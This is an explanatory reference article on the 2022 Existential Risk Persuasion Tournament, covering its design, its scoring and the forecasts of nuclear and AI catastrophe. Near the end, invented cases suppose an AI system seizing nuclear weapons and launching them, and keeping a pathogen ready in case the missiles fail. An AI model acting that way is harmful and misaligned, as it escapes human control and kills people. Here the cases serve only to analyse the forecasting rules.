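# AI and nuclear catastrophe in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

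## How the tournament worked and who took part

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise, from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions. The rest were experts, most of them on one of the dangers under discussion. Participants estimated how likely nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and other causes were to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

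The tournament's forecasts don't show how much of this century's nuclear risk is due to AI. FRI asked about nuclear weapons in one set of questions and about AI in another, and no question joined the two. The organisers did recognise that the risks could be connected. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which laid out the plan for such a tournament, begins with an imagined great-power war in the 2030s, fought with biological and nuclear weapons and made worse by automated weapons systems. Ezra Karger, an economist who is FRI's research director, said in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that FRI was not trying to isolate the risk from each source. He added that a participant who expects better AI to raise nuclear risk could reasonably give high forecasts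 for both AI and nuclear risk. The nuclear forecasts may therefore already include some AI risk.

### Why FRI ran it, and who took part

In the summer of 2021, Karger and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, applied for a grant to run the tournament. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which includes a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity. People often cited the table because they had nothing better. A number of people were also saying they had predicted the COVID-19 pandemic. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what many people thought about such risks but, as Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris, found only a quick poll at a conference, some think-tank reports and individuals' guesses. The definitions varied so much that the estimates were nearly impossible to compare.

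Tetlock's team had identified the superforecasters earlier, through the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US government. They were people who had been unusually accurate over a year or two on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. There is decent evidence that they stay accurate on questions of that kind, but nobody knows whether the skill carries over to events decades away or to technical subjects like AI.

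FRI recruited experts by writing to people in universities, industry and think tanks, asking its contacts to spread the word, and advertising. The advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), used the tournament's original name and invited anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". FRI offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Ten people would win $2,000 for filling in the application form, with better odds for those who answered its forecasting questions well. The popular blog Astral Codex Ten shared the offer with its readers in *Open Thread 222* (2022).

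About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publication record and work history, and a third settled the cases on which the two disagreed. FRI also tried to match the number of experts in each field to the number of questions about it. There were more questions on AI, so there were more AI experts: 30 of them answered the question about an AI catastrophe, while 13 nuclear experts answered the one about a nuclear catastrophe. (These are different people, and "domain expert" in FRI's tables means an expert in whichever risk the question is about.)

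Karger calls the participants a convenience sample, meaning that they were whoever was willing to take part, and they don't represent nuclear or AI experts at large. Commenters on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) quote a passage from the full report saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the gravest threats. This imbalance probably raised the experts' AI forecasts, though nobody knows by how much.

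The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the nuclear results. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses these figures, as does Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI. The reversed figures can't be right, because the nuclear summary lists 88 superforecasters answering the question about nuclear catastrophe. For the same question, it lists 13 nuclear experts, 45 experts in other fields and 15 generalists in existential risk, a total of 73, which is consistent with 80 experts taking part.

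FRI also asked similar questions of members of the public, who did not take part in the discussions. Of these, 478 answered the nuclear questions.

### The four stages

In the first stage, each participant gave forecasts without seeing anyone else's, so these first forecasts are the only fully independent judgments in the data.

In the second stage, FRI put superforecasters and experts into separate teams and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. The expert teams mixed all the fields, so a specialist in nuclear deterrence might debate with machine-learning researchers and people who study pandemics. FRI then merged the teams for the third stage, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other directly. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month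 before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

At each stage, FRI asked participants to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation. Each team also had to write a *rationale*, a summary of its members' arguments about a question. Members still made their own forecasts, so a rationale does not represent a consensus. Some members also wrote far more of the shared text than others, so it may omit arguments that influenced several people but that none of them wrote down. The rationales are nonetheless the only place to see whether forecasters had AI in mind when they estimated the risk of nuclear war.

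Participants debated in writing on an online platform, and the quality of the discussion was uneven. Karger, who read along as an administrator, found some exchanges excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". One participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, remembered being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting a week or more for replies, by which time the original train of thought was lost. This person's first forecast on a single pandemic question took about 90 minutes, half of the week's time at three hours a week. Few participants had changed their minds by the end of the tournament.

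Many participants dropped out, including 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts, according to another reader of the announcement. If those rates apply to all 169 participants, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. Yet the published "final stage" medians for nuclear catastrophe include forecasts from 88 superforecasters and 73 experts. FRI's summary does not explain the gap, but the medians probably include the last forecasts of people who had already left, so many of the experts' "final" forecasts would be early ones. Karger thinks the dropouts harmed the measurement of persuasion but had little effect on the overall forecasts, because those who stayed hardly changed theirs. That seems right for the larger groups, but is less certain for the 13 nuclear experts.

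### What the questions meant

FRI spent about six months on definitions, and the definition of an AI-caused catastrophe alone ran to some three pages. Two outcomes matter most.

A *catastrophe* is the death of more than 10% of living humans within five years. About eight billion people were alive in 2022, so that means more than 800 million deaths. The war that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock imagine in their opening kills "at least 600 million", ten times as many as the Second World War, but 600 million deaths would not be enough to count. *Extinction* means the end of humanity or its reduction to fewer than 5,000 people, so any extinction that happens within five years is also a catastrophe.

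FRI avoided the phrase "nuclear war" to prevent arguments over which uses of nuclear weapons amount to wars. A terrorist's bomb counts as much as a state's, but an accident at a nuclear power station does not count. Deciding exactly when a death counts as caused by nuclear weapons or by AI is harder and needs its own discussion.

Every participant had to forecast the main risks. Each was also randomly assigned some of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as AI benchmarks and the number of nuclear warheads, and could choose to answer more. This left some questions with few expert forecasts. Only four nuclear experts forecast whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and only one forecast the size of the world's nuclear arsenals. Karger now thinks FRI asked too many questions.

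After the tournament, most participants also answered a *postmortem survey*, which included conditional questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Such questions are the usual way to find out how much AI adds to another risk. In one, participants estimated the chance of human extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI there means cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally deep transformation. FRI didn't ask a matching question about nuclear catastrophe, though the answers would have helped a lot in estimating how much AI adds to that risk.

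FRI reports each group's *median*, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, because a few extreme answers can change an average a lot but barely affect a median. For the 13 nuclear experts, the median is the seventh answer, and it could easily have been another number if one or two different experts had signed up.

The *annual hazard* is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. FRI instead asked for the total chance by a certain date, so one has to convert between the two. For illustration, suppose the hazard is a steady 0.1% a year. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 0.999, and the chance of getting through all 78 years from 2023 to 2100 is 0.999 to the 78th power, or about 0.925. The total risk by 2100 is therefore about 7.5%. This calculation assumes a steady hazard, which is doubtful if AI changes the danger partway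 through the century.

### How FRI scored the forecasts

For questions with an early answer, FRI held money in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 using a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to do best by stating what they really believe. The best-known such rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 4% chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.04 × 0.96² + 0.96 × 0.04², or 0.0384. Saying 10% instead raises the expected score to 0.042, and saying 0% raises it to 0.04. Both are only slightly worse than the honest forecast, and for the tiny probabilities common in this field, forecasters have almost no incentive to work out the exact figure.

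Bonuses for accurate forecasts don't work for questions about 2050 or 2100, because few people will adjust a forecast for a bonus payable in 78 years, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. For years after 2030, FRI therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Participants gave their own probability, then guessed the superforecasters' median and the experts' median on the same question. FRI could check those guesses as soon as the forecasts were in.

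In an invented example, two participants, Ana and Ben, answer a question on which the superforecasters' median turns out to be 5% and the experts' 12%. The penalty in this example is the sum of the squared errors on both guesses, measured in percentage points.

| | Own forecast | Guess for superforecasters | Guess for experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 6% | 10% | 1² + 2² = 5 |
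| Ben | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0² + 7² = 49 |

Ana scores much better because she knew roughly where each group stood. Her own forecast is far above both medians, but it doesn't count toward the score. Ben agreed exactly with the superforecasters but lost badly because he assumed the experts would agree too.

Karger and colleagues argue in their design paper that this method should lead forecasters towards the truth, though their argument is about a slightly different set-up. In that set-up, the organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median. The teams can't talk to each other, but each knows that the other is equally able and is working on the same problem. If you expect the other team to study the evidence and report its best estimate, your best move is to do the same, because your estimate will probably be close to theirs. The same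 holds for them, so honest effort is an equilibrium, meaning that neither team gains by departing from it alone.

If each team expected the other to write 50% without thinking, writing 50% would score as well as careful forecasting. Teams could also collude. The paper proposes designing the rules to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive, but concedes that much depends on messy details that game theory doesn't cover.

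Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. Karger describes a trial in which FRI researchers split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them short-run questions with checkable answers. The first group had no incentive to be accurate, the second earned money for being close to the truth, and the third earned money for being close to what superforecasters said. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. This is encouraging for short-run questions, but Hadshar notes that there is little evidence either way on whether a good reciprocal score goes with accuracy over decades.

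The XPT also differed from the simple two-team version of reciprocal scoring. Its participants predicted the forecasts of two groups, experts and superforecasters, that they had reason to think would differ. A participant who believed the experts were biased would score well by predicting that bias, so the score would measure how well the participant knew the experts. Something similar appeared in the results. The superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

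Hadshar describes the forecasts for years after 2030 as incentivised. Karger, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, explains more exactly that the money depended on participants' guesses about other people's forecasts, while their own forecasts, which are the ones FRI mostly reports, were "unincentivised". This affects nearly every long-run number from the tournament. Participants earned or lost nothing by saying 4% rather than 8% for nuclear catastrophe by 2100, though the incentive may have helped indirectly by making them think harder about the question.

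FRI also paid for persuasion, with prizes for good rationales and bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasively and predicted the other participants' forecasts well.

### Publication

FRI released the results on 10 July 2023 in a working paper of roughly 750 pages, *Forecasting Existential Risks: Evidence from a Long-Run Forecasting Tournament*. It then published a series of shorter posts on nuclear weapons, AI and other subjects. Karger advises against reading the whole paper.

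An 18-page journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The working paper is mostly a catalogue of forecasts and arguments on each risk. The article focuses more on why so few participants changed their views during four months of paid debate, and suggests that they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. Its abstract singles out AI and does not mention nuclear weapons.

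The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public reviews of research, had evaluated the working paper before the journal article appeared. It later had the AI model Claude compare the two versions, and reported under FRI's announcement that the journal article seemed to address some of the reviewers' points but left out several larger ones, including a request for more statistical inference. That omission matters more for the nuclear forecasts than for most, because there were only 13 nuclear experts. The working paper is still the fuller source on the nuclear questions, since it includes long summaries of each team's arguments.

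FRI has since begun scoring the forecasts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (FRI, 2025) reports that 38 of 172 questions had resolved. The 172 presumably counts each date as a separate question. The next batch is due to resolve in 2030.

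## The nuclear and AI forecasts side by side

The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe. Nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, and AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%. The nuclear figures in the table below come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s summary of its nuclear results. The AI figures and the superforecasters' totals come from Hadshar. The experts' totals come from FRI's announcement, which gives them only for 2100.

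| Outcome | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear experts | 13 | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | Superforecasters | – | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
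| Catastrophe, any cause | All experts | – | – | – | 20% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear extinction | Nuclear experts | 13 | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, any cause | Superforecasters | – | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Extinction, any cause | All experts | – | – | – | 6% |

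FRI asked about the risk from any cause as a separate question, so that figure is not the sum of the other answers. The ratios, sums and ranges that follow are this reference's calculations unless otherwise credited.

### Which risk each group put higher

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but less likely to cause extinction. They put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at nearly twice that of an AI catastrophe, and the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at about five times that of extinction from nuclear weapons. Hadshar describes their AI extinction risk as roughly ten times the nuclear risk for both 2050 and 2100, but the median forecasts give a ratio of three for 2050 and five for 2100.

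The order also depends on the date. For 2030, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe, and extinction from nuclear weapons ten times as likely as extinction from AI. In their forecasts for 2050, AI is the more likely cause of extinction. They saw nuclear war as an existing danger and AI as mostly a future one. Between 2030 and 2100, their forecast of nuclear catastrophe grows eightfold, while their forecast of AI catastrophe grows more than two hundredfold.

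The experts' forecasts are harder to compare, because the 8% and the 12% come from different people. The 13 nuclear specialists might rate AI much lower than the AI specialists do, or higher. The 45 experts from other fields who answered the nuclear question also had a median of 8%, and most of them were probably AI experts. So the AI experts probably considered AI the more likely cause of a catastrophe. There is no similar figure for how the nuclear experts saw AI.

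### How far apart the groups were

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| AI catastrophe | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| AI extinction | 7.9 | 2.6 |

FRI's announcement reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. When compared as ratios, their forecasts are close only for nuclear catastrophe. The ratio between the two groups' forecasts is almost as large for nuclear extinction as for AI extinction, but the nuclear extinction forecasts are both so small that they differ by only half a percentage point.

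In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger points out that anyone who multiplies a probability by a cost, as in a cost-benefit analysis, should care about ratios, because a tenfold difference in the forecast becomes a tenfold difference in expected damage. Someone who wants to keep a risk below a threshold, such as 5%, should care about the absolute level. Of the AI experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2.13%, only the experts' forecast exceeds that threshold.

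The experts' figure for nuclear catastrophe is about double the superforecasters' at all three dates. The ratio is much larger for near-term AI forecasts, at 35 for a catastrophe by 2030 and 200 for extinction by 2030. People's difficulty in telling tiny probabilities apart may partly explain this, although such probabilities don't always produce disagreement. Karger reports that experts and superforecasters gave virtually identical answers, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids.

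### From catastrophe to extinction

Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how likely a group thought a catastrophe was to cause human extinction. For nuclear weapons by 2100, this is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for nuclear experts. For AI, it is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts. Superforecasters and experts both thought humanity would very probably survive a nuclear catastrophe, and were much less sure about an AI one. This weakly suggests that they didn't picture AI catastrophes mainly as nuclear wars.

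The same division shows where the forecasters disagreed. AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe 5.6 times as high as superforecasters did, but the probability that such a catastrophe would end in extinction only 1.4 times as high. Multiplying these factors gives the 7.9-fold gap on extinction from AI. For nuclear weapons, the corresponding factors were 2 and 3.7. So forecasters disagreed mostly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, but more about how severe a nuclear catastrophe would be than whether one would occur.

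Superforecasters and nuclear experts nearly agreed on a smaller question, which fits this reading. According to FRI's nuclear summary, 37 superforecasters gave a median 4% chance that a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. The nuclear experts' median was 4.5%, though only four of them answered.

### The spread within each group

Forecasts varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million, but one superforecaster answered 21.9% in the first stage.

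FRI has released the individual forecasts, in which about 160 participants of all kinds estimated the probability of nuclear extinction by 2100. Ten of them answered exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from about 0.0007% to 4%, and the highest was 50%. For AI extinction, the middle 90% ran from about 0.0001% to 37%, the highest answer was 92%, and seven people answered exactly zero. Most of the zeros came from superforecasters, which is odd because they should know that a probability of exactly zero means no evidence could change the forecaster's mind.

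A sevenfold difference between two medians is modest compared with these ranges. According to FRI's announcement, participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high forecasts for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Part of the spread therefore reflects differences in how worried people are about these risks in general.

### What a median of 13 people can bear

If the 13 nuclear experts were a random draw from all nuclear experts, we could be at least 95% confident that the median for all nuclear experts lay between the third-lowest and third-highest of the 13 answers. That range leaves out only two answers at each end. For the 88 superforecasters, the same method gives a range from the 35th answer to the 54th, which covers only the middle 20. Since the 13 experts were volunteers and not a random draw, the true uncertainty is larger than the method allows for.

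Other experts' forecasts give some support to the 13 nuclear specialists' 8% forecast for nuclear catastrophe. The median was 8% among 45 experts from other fields and 7.24% among 15 generalists in existential risk. Neither group specialized in nuclear weapons, and they had been debating in the same teams, so this support is weaker than an independent check. Still, "about 8%" fairly describes what the tournament's experts thought.

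The extinction figure is less reliable. The nuclear experts gave 0.55%, the experts from other fields 0.19%, and the generalists 0.7%. The published figure could well have been half as large if the group of 13 nuclear experts had been slightly different.

A larger group's median can also shift when a few people are left out. Of the 88 superforecasters, 78 answered the postmortem survey, and Hadshar reports the tournament forecasts of those 78 separately. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88, so leaving out ten people lowered it by about 40%. Leaving out eight of the 29 AI experts lowered their median from 3% to 2%.

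A reader commenting under FRI's announcement was surprised at how narrow the confidence intervals in the full report were. For total extinction risk by 2100, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only twice the bottom, and for the existential risk generalists it was five times. Another commenter explained that these intervals cover only the uncertainty about each group's median forecast. They do not include each forecaster's own uncertainty, so an interval can be narrow even when the group's members are very unsure of the answer. The intervals are narrow partly because many people round to the same few numbers.

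### Why ratios of medians are only a guide

The person in the middle on one question need not be in the middle on another. In an invented example with three forecasters, Ada gives 1% for a nuclear catastrophe and 2% for an AI catastrophe, Bo gives 4% and 5%, and Cy gives 6% and 0.5%. The medians are 4% for nuclear weapons and 2% for AI, almost the same as the superforecasters' real ones. Two of the three forecasters think an AI catastrophe is more likely, even though the nuclear median is twice the AI median. The medians alone therefore don't show that most superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one. For the same reason, the 2% and 18% chances of going from catastrophe to extinction may not match what any typical superforecaster believed.

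The medians for individual causes also don't add up to the median for total extinction risk. By 2050, superforecasters gave 0.03% for extinction from AI and 0.01% from nuclear weapons, but 0.3% for extinction from any cause. By 2100, their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, natural disasters and pathogens (the last from the postmortem survey) add up to 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Some forecasters may have had other causes in mind, but a gap like this can also appear if different people worry about different things. If a third of a group fears only AI, a third only nuclear weapons and a third only pathogens, the median for each cause will be close to zero even though everyone sees a substantial total risk. Overlap between the risks can't explain the gap, because it would make the total smaller than the sum.

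The catastrophe forecasts are more consistent with each other than the extinction forecasts are. Superforecasters' medians for the same four causes add up to about 8% by 2100, and their stated total was 9.05%. This is one reason to trust calculations based on the catastrophe figures more than those based on the extinction figures.

In the same podcast interview, Karger advises running any calculation with each group's forecast in turn. If the conclusion is the same both times, it doesn't matter much which group you trust, but if it changes, he says you should be less confident in it. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, since both could be too high or both too low.

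### What members of the public said

FRI's public survey sampled college graduates, mostly from the UK and US. Their median probabilities by 2100 were 10% for a nuclear catastrophe and 2% for nuclear extinction, both higher than any tournament group's. Their medians of 2% for AI extinction and 5% for extinction from any cause fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, which initially made Karger wonder whether the tournament had been worthwhile.

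The public put the risk of nuclear extinction at 1% by both 2030 and 2050. Superforecasters put it at 0.001% by 2030, a thousand times lower. Many respondents probably used 1% to mean "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind.

FRI found stronger evidence of this when it went back to the respondents and showed them the probabilities of some known rare events. With these for comparison, their median estimate for extinction from AI dropped from 2% to one in 30 million, and for extinction from any cause from 5% to one in 15 million. The lower numbers aren't necessarily right, since several respondents simply chose the lowest remaining probability when FRI removed the rarest events from the list.

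As of the 2024 interview, FRI hadn't tried this on superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting under the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on them, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Another commenter replied that the public's answers had fallen by a factor of about a million, so even a much weaker effect could change the experts' figures enormously. Both points seem right. The extinction forecasts are the most vulnerable to this effect, since nobody gets regular practice with figures as low as 0.074%, while forecasts of 4% or 8% are less vulnerable. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons may also be more reliable than the individual figures, because FRI asked about both in the same way.

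### How participants would divide the money

FRI also asked participants how they would divide resources between risks, once when they joined and again in the postmortem survey. Hadshar reports three such questions. One was about an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk, and another was about the time of 100 new researchers. In the third, participants had $50 billion to allocate in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything to avoid catastrophic risks.

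In the survey they took when they joined, both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions. They did so again in the postmortem survey, except that superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI safety was underfunded given what others were already spending. If so, even someone who thought nuclear weapons were the greater danger could expect an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers to do more good in AI safety. The $50 billion question excluded existing spending, and AI's share was smaller on that question than on the others. The wording may also have mattered, because the $10,000 question was about existential risk, where superforecasters put AI ahead, while the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk, where they put nuclear weapons ahead. But the wording doesn't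 explain why the superforecasters changed their minds between the two surveys.

We can infer little from these answers about how participants connected the two dangers, because someone who feared that AI would make nuclear war more likely could reasonably have put the money into either.

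## Which question a nuclear war caused by AI counts under

A nuclear war that AI helped to start could count as both a nuclear catastrophe and an AI catastrophe in the XPT. FRI seems to have used the same test of causation for both, and an event can have more than one cause under that test. Whether a particular war would count as both depends on what the AI did and when.

### The rules

The nuclear question covers catastrophes caused by "incidents involving nuclear weapons". The weapons have to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. They are a direct cause if the explosions themselves kill people. To be a proximate cause, they have to pass a *but-for test*, meaning the catastrophe would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before it.

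FRI suggested applying this test by asking whether the event would have been dramatically less likely if the weapons had unexpectedly failed to work. If not, the weapons were not a proximate cause.

Deaths from *nuclear winter* count too. Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop failure that would follow if fires started by nuclear explosions filled the upper atmosphere with soot. A war that kills 3% of humanity directly could still pass the 10% threshold for a catastrophe if famine kills another 8%.

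The five-year period for counting deaths must start on or after 15 June 2022 and end before the date in the question. A war in 2098 could still count towards the 2100 forecast, because the five years can begin before the war, but people who starved after the deadline would not count. If reasonable people disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened, a panel of experts decides.

The clearest published statement of the rule for AI concerns extinction and appears in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a later FRI study that reused the XPT's definition. *Conditional Trees* counts extinction as "due to AI" if AI was the direct or proximate cause. It gives the same but-for test, with the same requirement of substantial involvement within one year. For an AI catastrophe, Hadshar gives the required death toll but not the rule for deciding what counts as caused by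 AI.

So it is an inference that the AI catastrophe question also used this test. The inference is probably right, because FRI seems to have worked from a template. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the tournament's question about engineered pathogens, which also uses the phrase "the cause of death, within a 5-year period", though with a threshold of 1%. The verdicts below depend on this inference.

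Lawyers use "proximate cause" differently. Ifrah Law's *A Modest Proposal to Reduce AI Liability*, which discusses whether a chatbot company could be liable for a user's death, explains that a civil plaintiff generally has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct and that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. FRI left out foreseeability, so image-recognition software could count as the proximate cause of a war even if the company that sold it had no idea an army would use it to look for missiles.

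Some courts instead test whether the defendant was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites a 1991 California decision that adopted this test for negligence cases. The choice of test matters when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose an AI system recommends a launch when a general has already decided to order one. The war would have happened without the AI, so the AI fails the but-for test, but a court might well call it a substantial factor. FRI's rule also contains the word "substantial", but as a condition added to the but-for test.

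### One war can count twice

A but-for test doesn't divide an event between its causes. If a crash required both a drunk driver and a broken traffic light, each passes the test for the whole crash. Similarly, a war might have been extremely unlikely without nuclear weapons and also extremely unlikely without AI.

The superforecasters' forecasts of 4% for nuclear catastrophe and 2.13% for AI catastrophe may therefore overlap, in which case their sum, 6.13%, counts some wars twice. Suppose that, out of 100 possible futures, four contain a nuclear catastrophe and two contain an AI catastrophe, but one future is in both groups because AI started its nuclear war. Five futures then contain a catastrophe of either kind, while adding the two risks would give six. Subtracting the AI forecast from the nuclear one doesn't make sense either, because many AI catastrophes might not involve nuclear weapons.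 The medians limit how large the overlap can be but don't determine its size.

We also can't tell from the rules how participants themselves classified these wars. According to Hadshar, some teams listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but a participant might have considered such a war for only one of the questions.

FRI could have avoided the problem by making the categories mutually exclusive. It did something like this in a 2023 follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a survey that separated extinction AI causes on purpose, extinction it causes unintentionally, extinction through misuse of AI, and disasters short of extinction. The survey defined these outcomes so that no two could both happen, which allows their probabilities to be added. But all of them involved AI.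 For the XPT, FRI would have needed a separate category for nuclear wars caused by AI.

Another option is to ask for the share directly. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question, listed beside lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), that asks whether an AI failure will be responsible for a global catastrophe if one occurs. The forecast from 433 forecasters was 27%. That figure covers catastrophes of every kind, so it isn't an estimate of AI's share of nuclear risk, but a similar question about nuclear catastrophes would have provided one.

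### Five cases

All five of these invented cases count under the nuclear question because in each one, nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe before the deadline. This is the report's own interpretation of the rules.

| What happens | Nuclear question | AI question |
|---|---|---|
| An AI warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, and a government launches its missiles | Yes | Yes, unless an ordinary system would have made the same mistake |
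| An AI system seizes nuclear weapons or triggers their launch | Yes | Yes |
| AI makes a disarming first strike look feasible, and one side attacks | Yes | Only if the war would have been extremely unlikely without AI |
| An AI arms race ends in war ten years later | Yes | No, unless AI also played a substantial part in the last year |
| Two countries go to war over who leads in AI | Yes | Unclear |

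In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. If his superiors had believed the warning and launched, the resulting war would have counted under the nuclear question. The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask about nuclear weapons that go off by accident, but its nuclear summary treats a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm as a separate case.

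Under the AI question, a human can have given the order, as long as they would almost certainly not have given it without the AI's warning. It is hard to decide what would have been there instead of the AI. The Soviet system produced its false alarm without anything like modern AI. If an older system would have made the same error, the war would have been likely anyway and the AI does not meet the test. FRI's suggestion of imagining an unexpected failure is also hard to apply here, because the warning system has already failed. Imagining that someone had switched it off is more useful.

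The clearest case of a war that counts under both the AI question and the nuclear question is one in which an AI takes control of nuclear weapons and launches them. It counts under both because nobody would have launched the weapons without the AI, and the deaths come from nuclear explosions.

If the AI is trying to kill people and has a pathogen ready in case the missiles fail, nuclear weapons would not be a proximate cause, because the missiles' failure would barely reduce the chance of mass death. Nuclear weapons would still be the direct cause of the deaths from the explosions, and a direct cause is enough. Deaths from nuclear winter would be harder to classify.

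A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. This is hard because countries hide missiles on trucks and in submarines. If a government had AI that could find them from satellite images and sonar, it might decide that such an attack would work. The other government might also launch first, for fear of losing its weapons. Both could happen even if the AI worked poorly, as long as the governments believed it worked well.

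Whether a nuclear war counts under the AI question depends on how likely the war was without AI. If the two countries were at peace and one attacked only because its new AI system had found every enemy submarine, the war would count. But suppose they were already in a crisis with a 30% chance of nuclear war, and AI raised the chance to 60%. Under a strict reading of the rule, that war would not count as an AI catastrophe, because a war with a 30% chance of happening without AI is not "extremely unlikely". A panel might be more lenient, especially if it had transcripts of leaders discussing what the AI had found.

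In one hypothetical case, two countries spend the 2040s racing to build autonomous weapons. They come to distrust each other, abandon their arms-control treaties and expand their nuclear forces. Both later give up the autonomous weapons, but the hostility remains, and in the 2050s a border dispute turns into a nuclear war. Historians might agree that the war would have been extremely unlikely without the AI race. It still would not count as caused by AI, because AI had no substantial involvement in the year before the war.

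A war that began while a race was still going on would be easier to count. Both sides would have military AI in their weapons and plans, so the one-year condition would probably be met, and people would instead argue about whether the war would have happened without it.

One country could bomb another's data centres because it fears that its rival is about to build AI powerful enough to dominate the world, and the fighting could turn nuclear. The war would not have happened without AI, so AI passes a literal but-for test. It is less clear whether AI was substantially *involved*, because it may not have chosen a target, raised an alarm or fired anything. Similarly, people don't say that oil killed the soldiers in a war over oil. The question was about deaths that AI causes, so this war seems to fit its wording better than its purpose, and the panel would have to decide which to follow.

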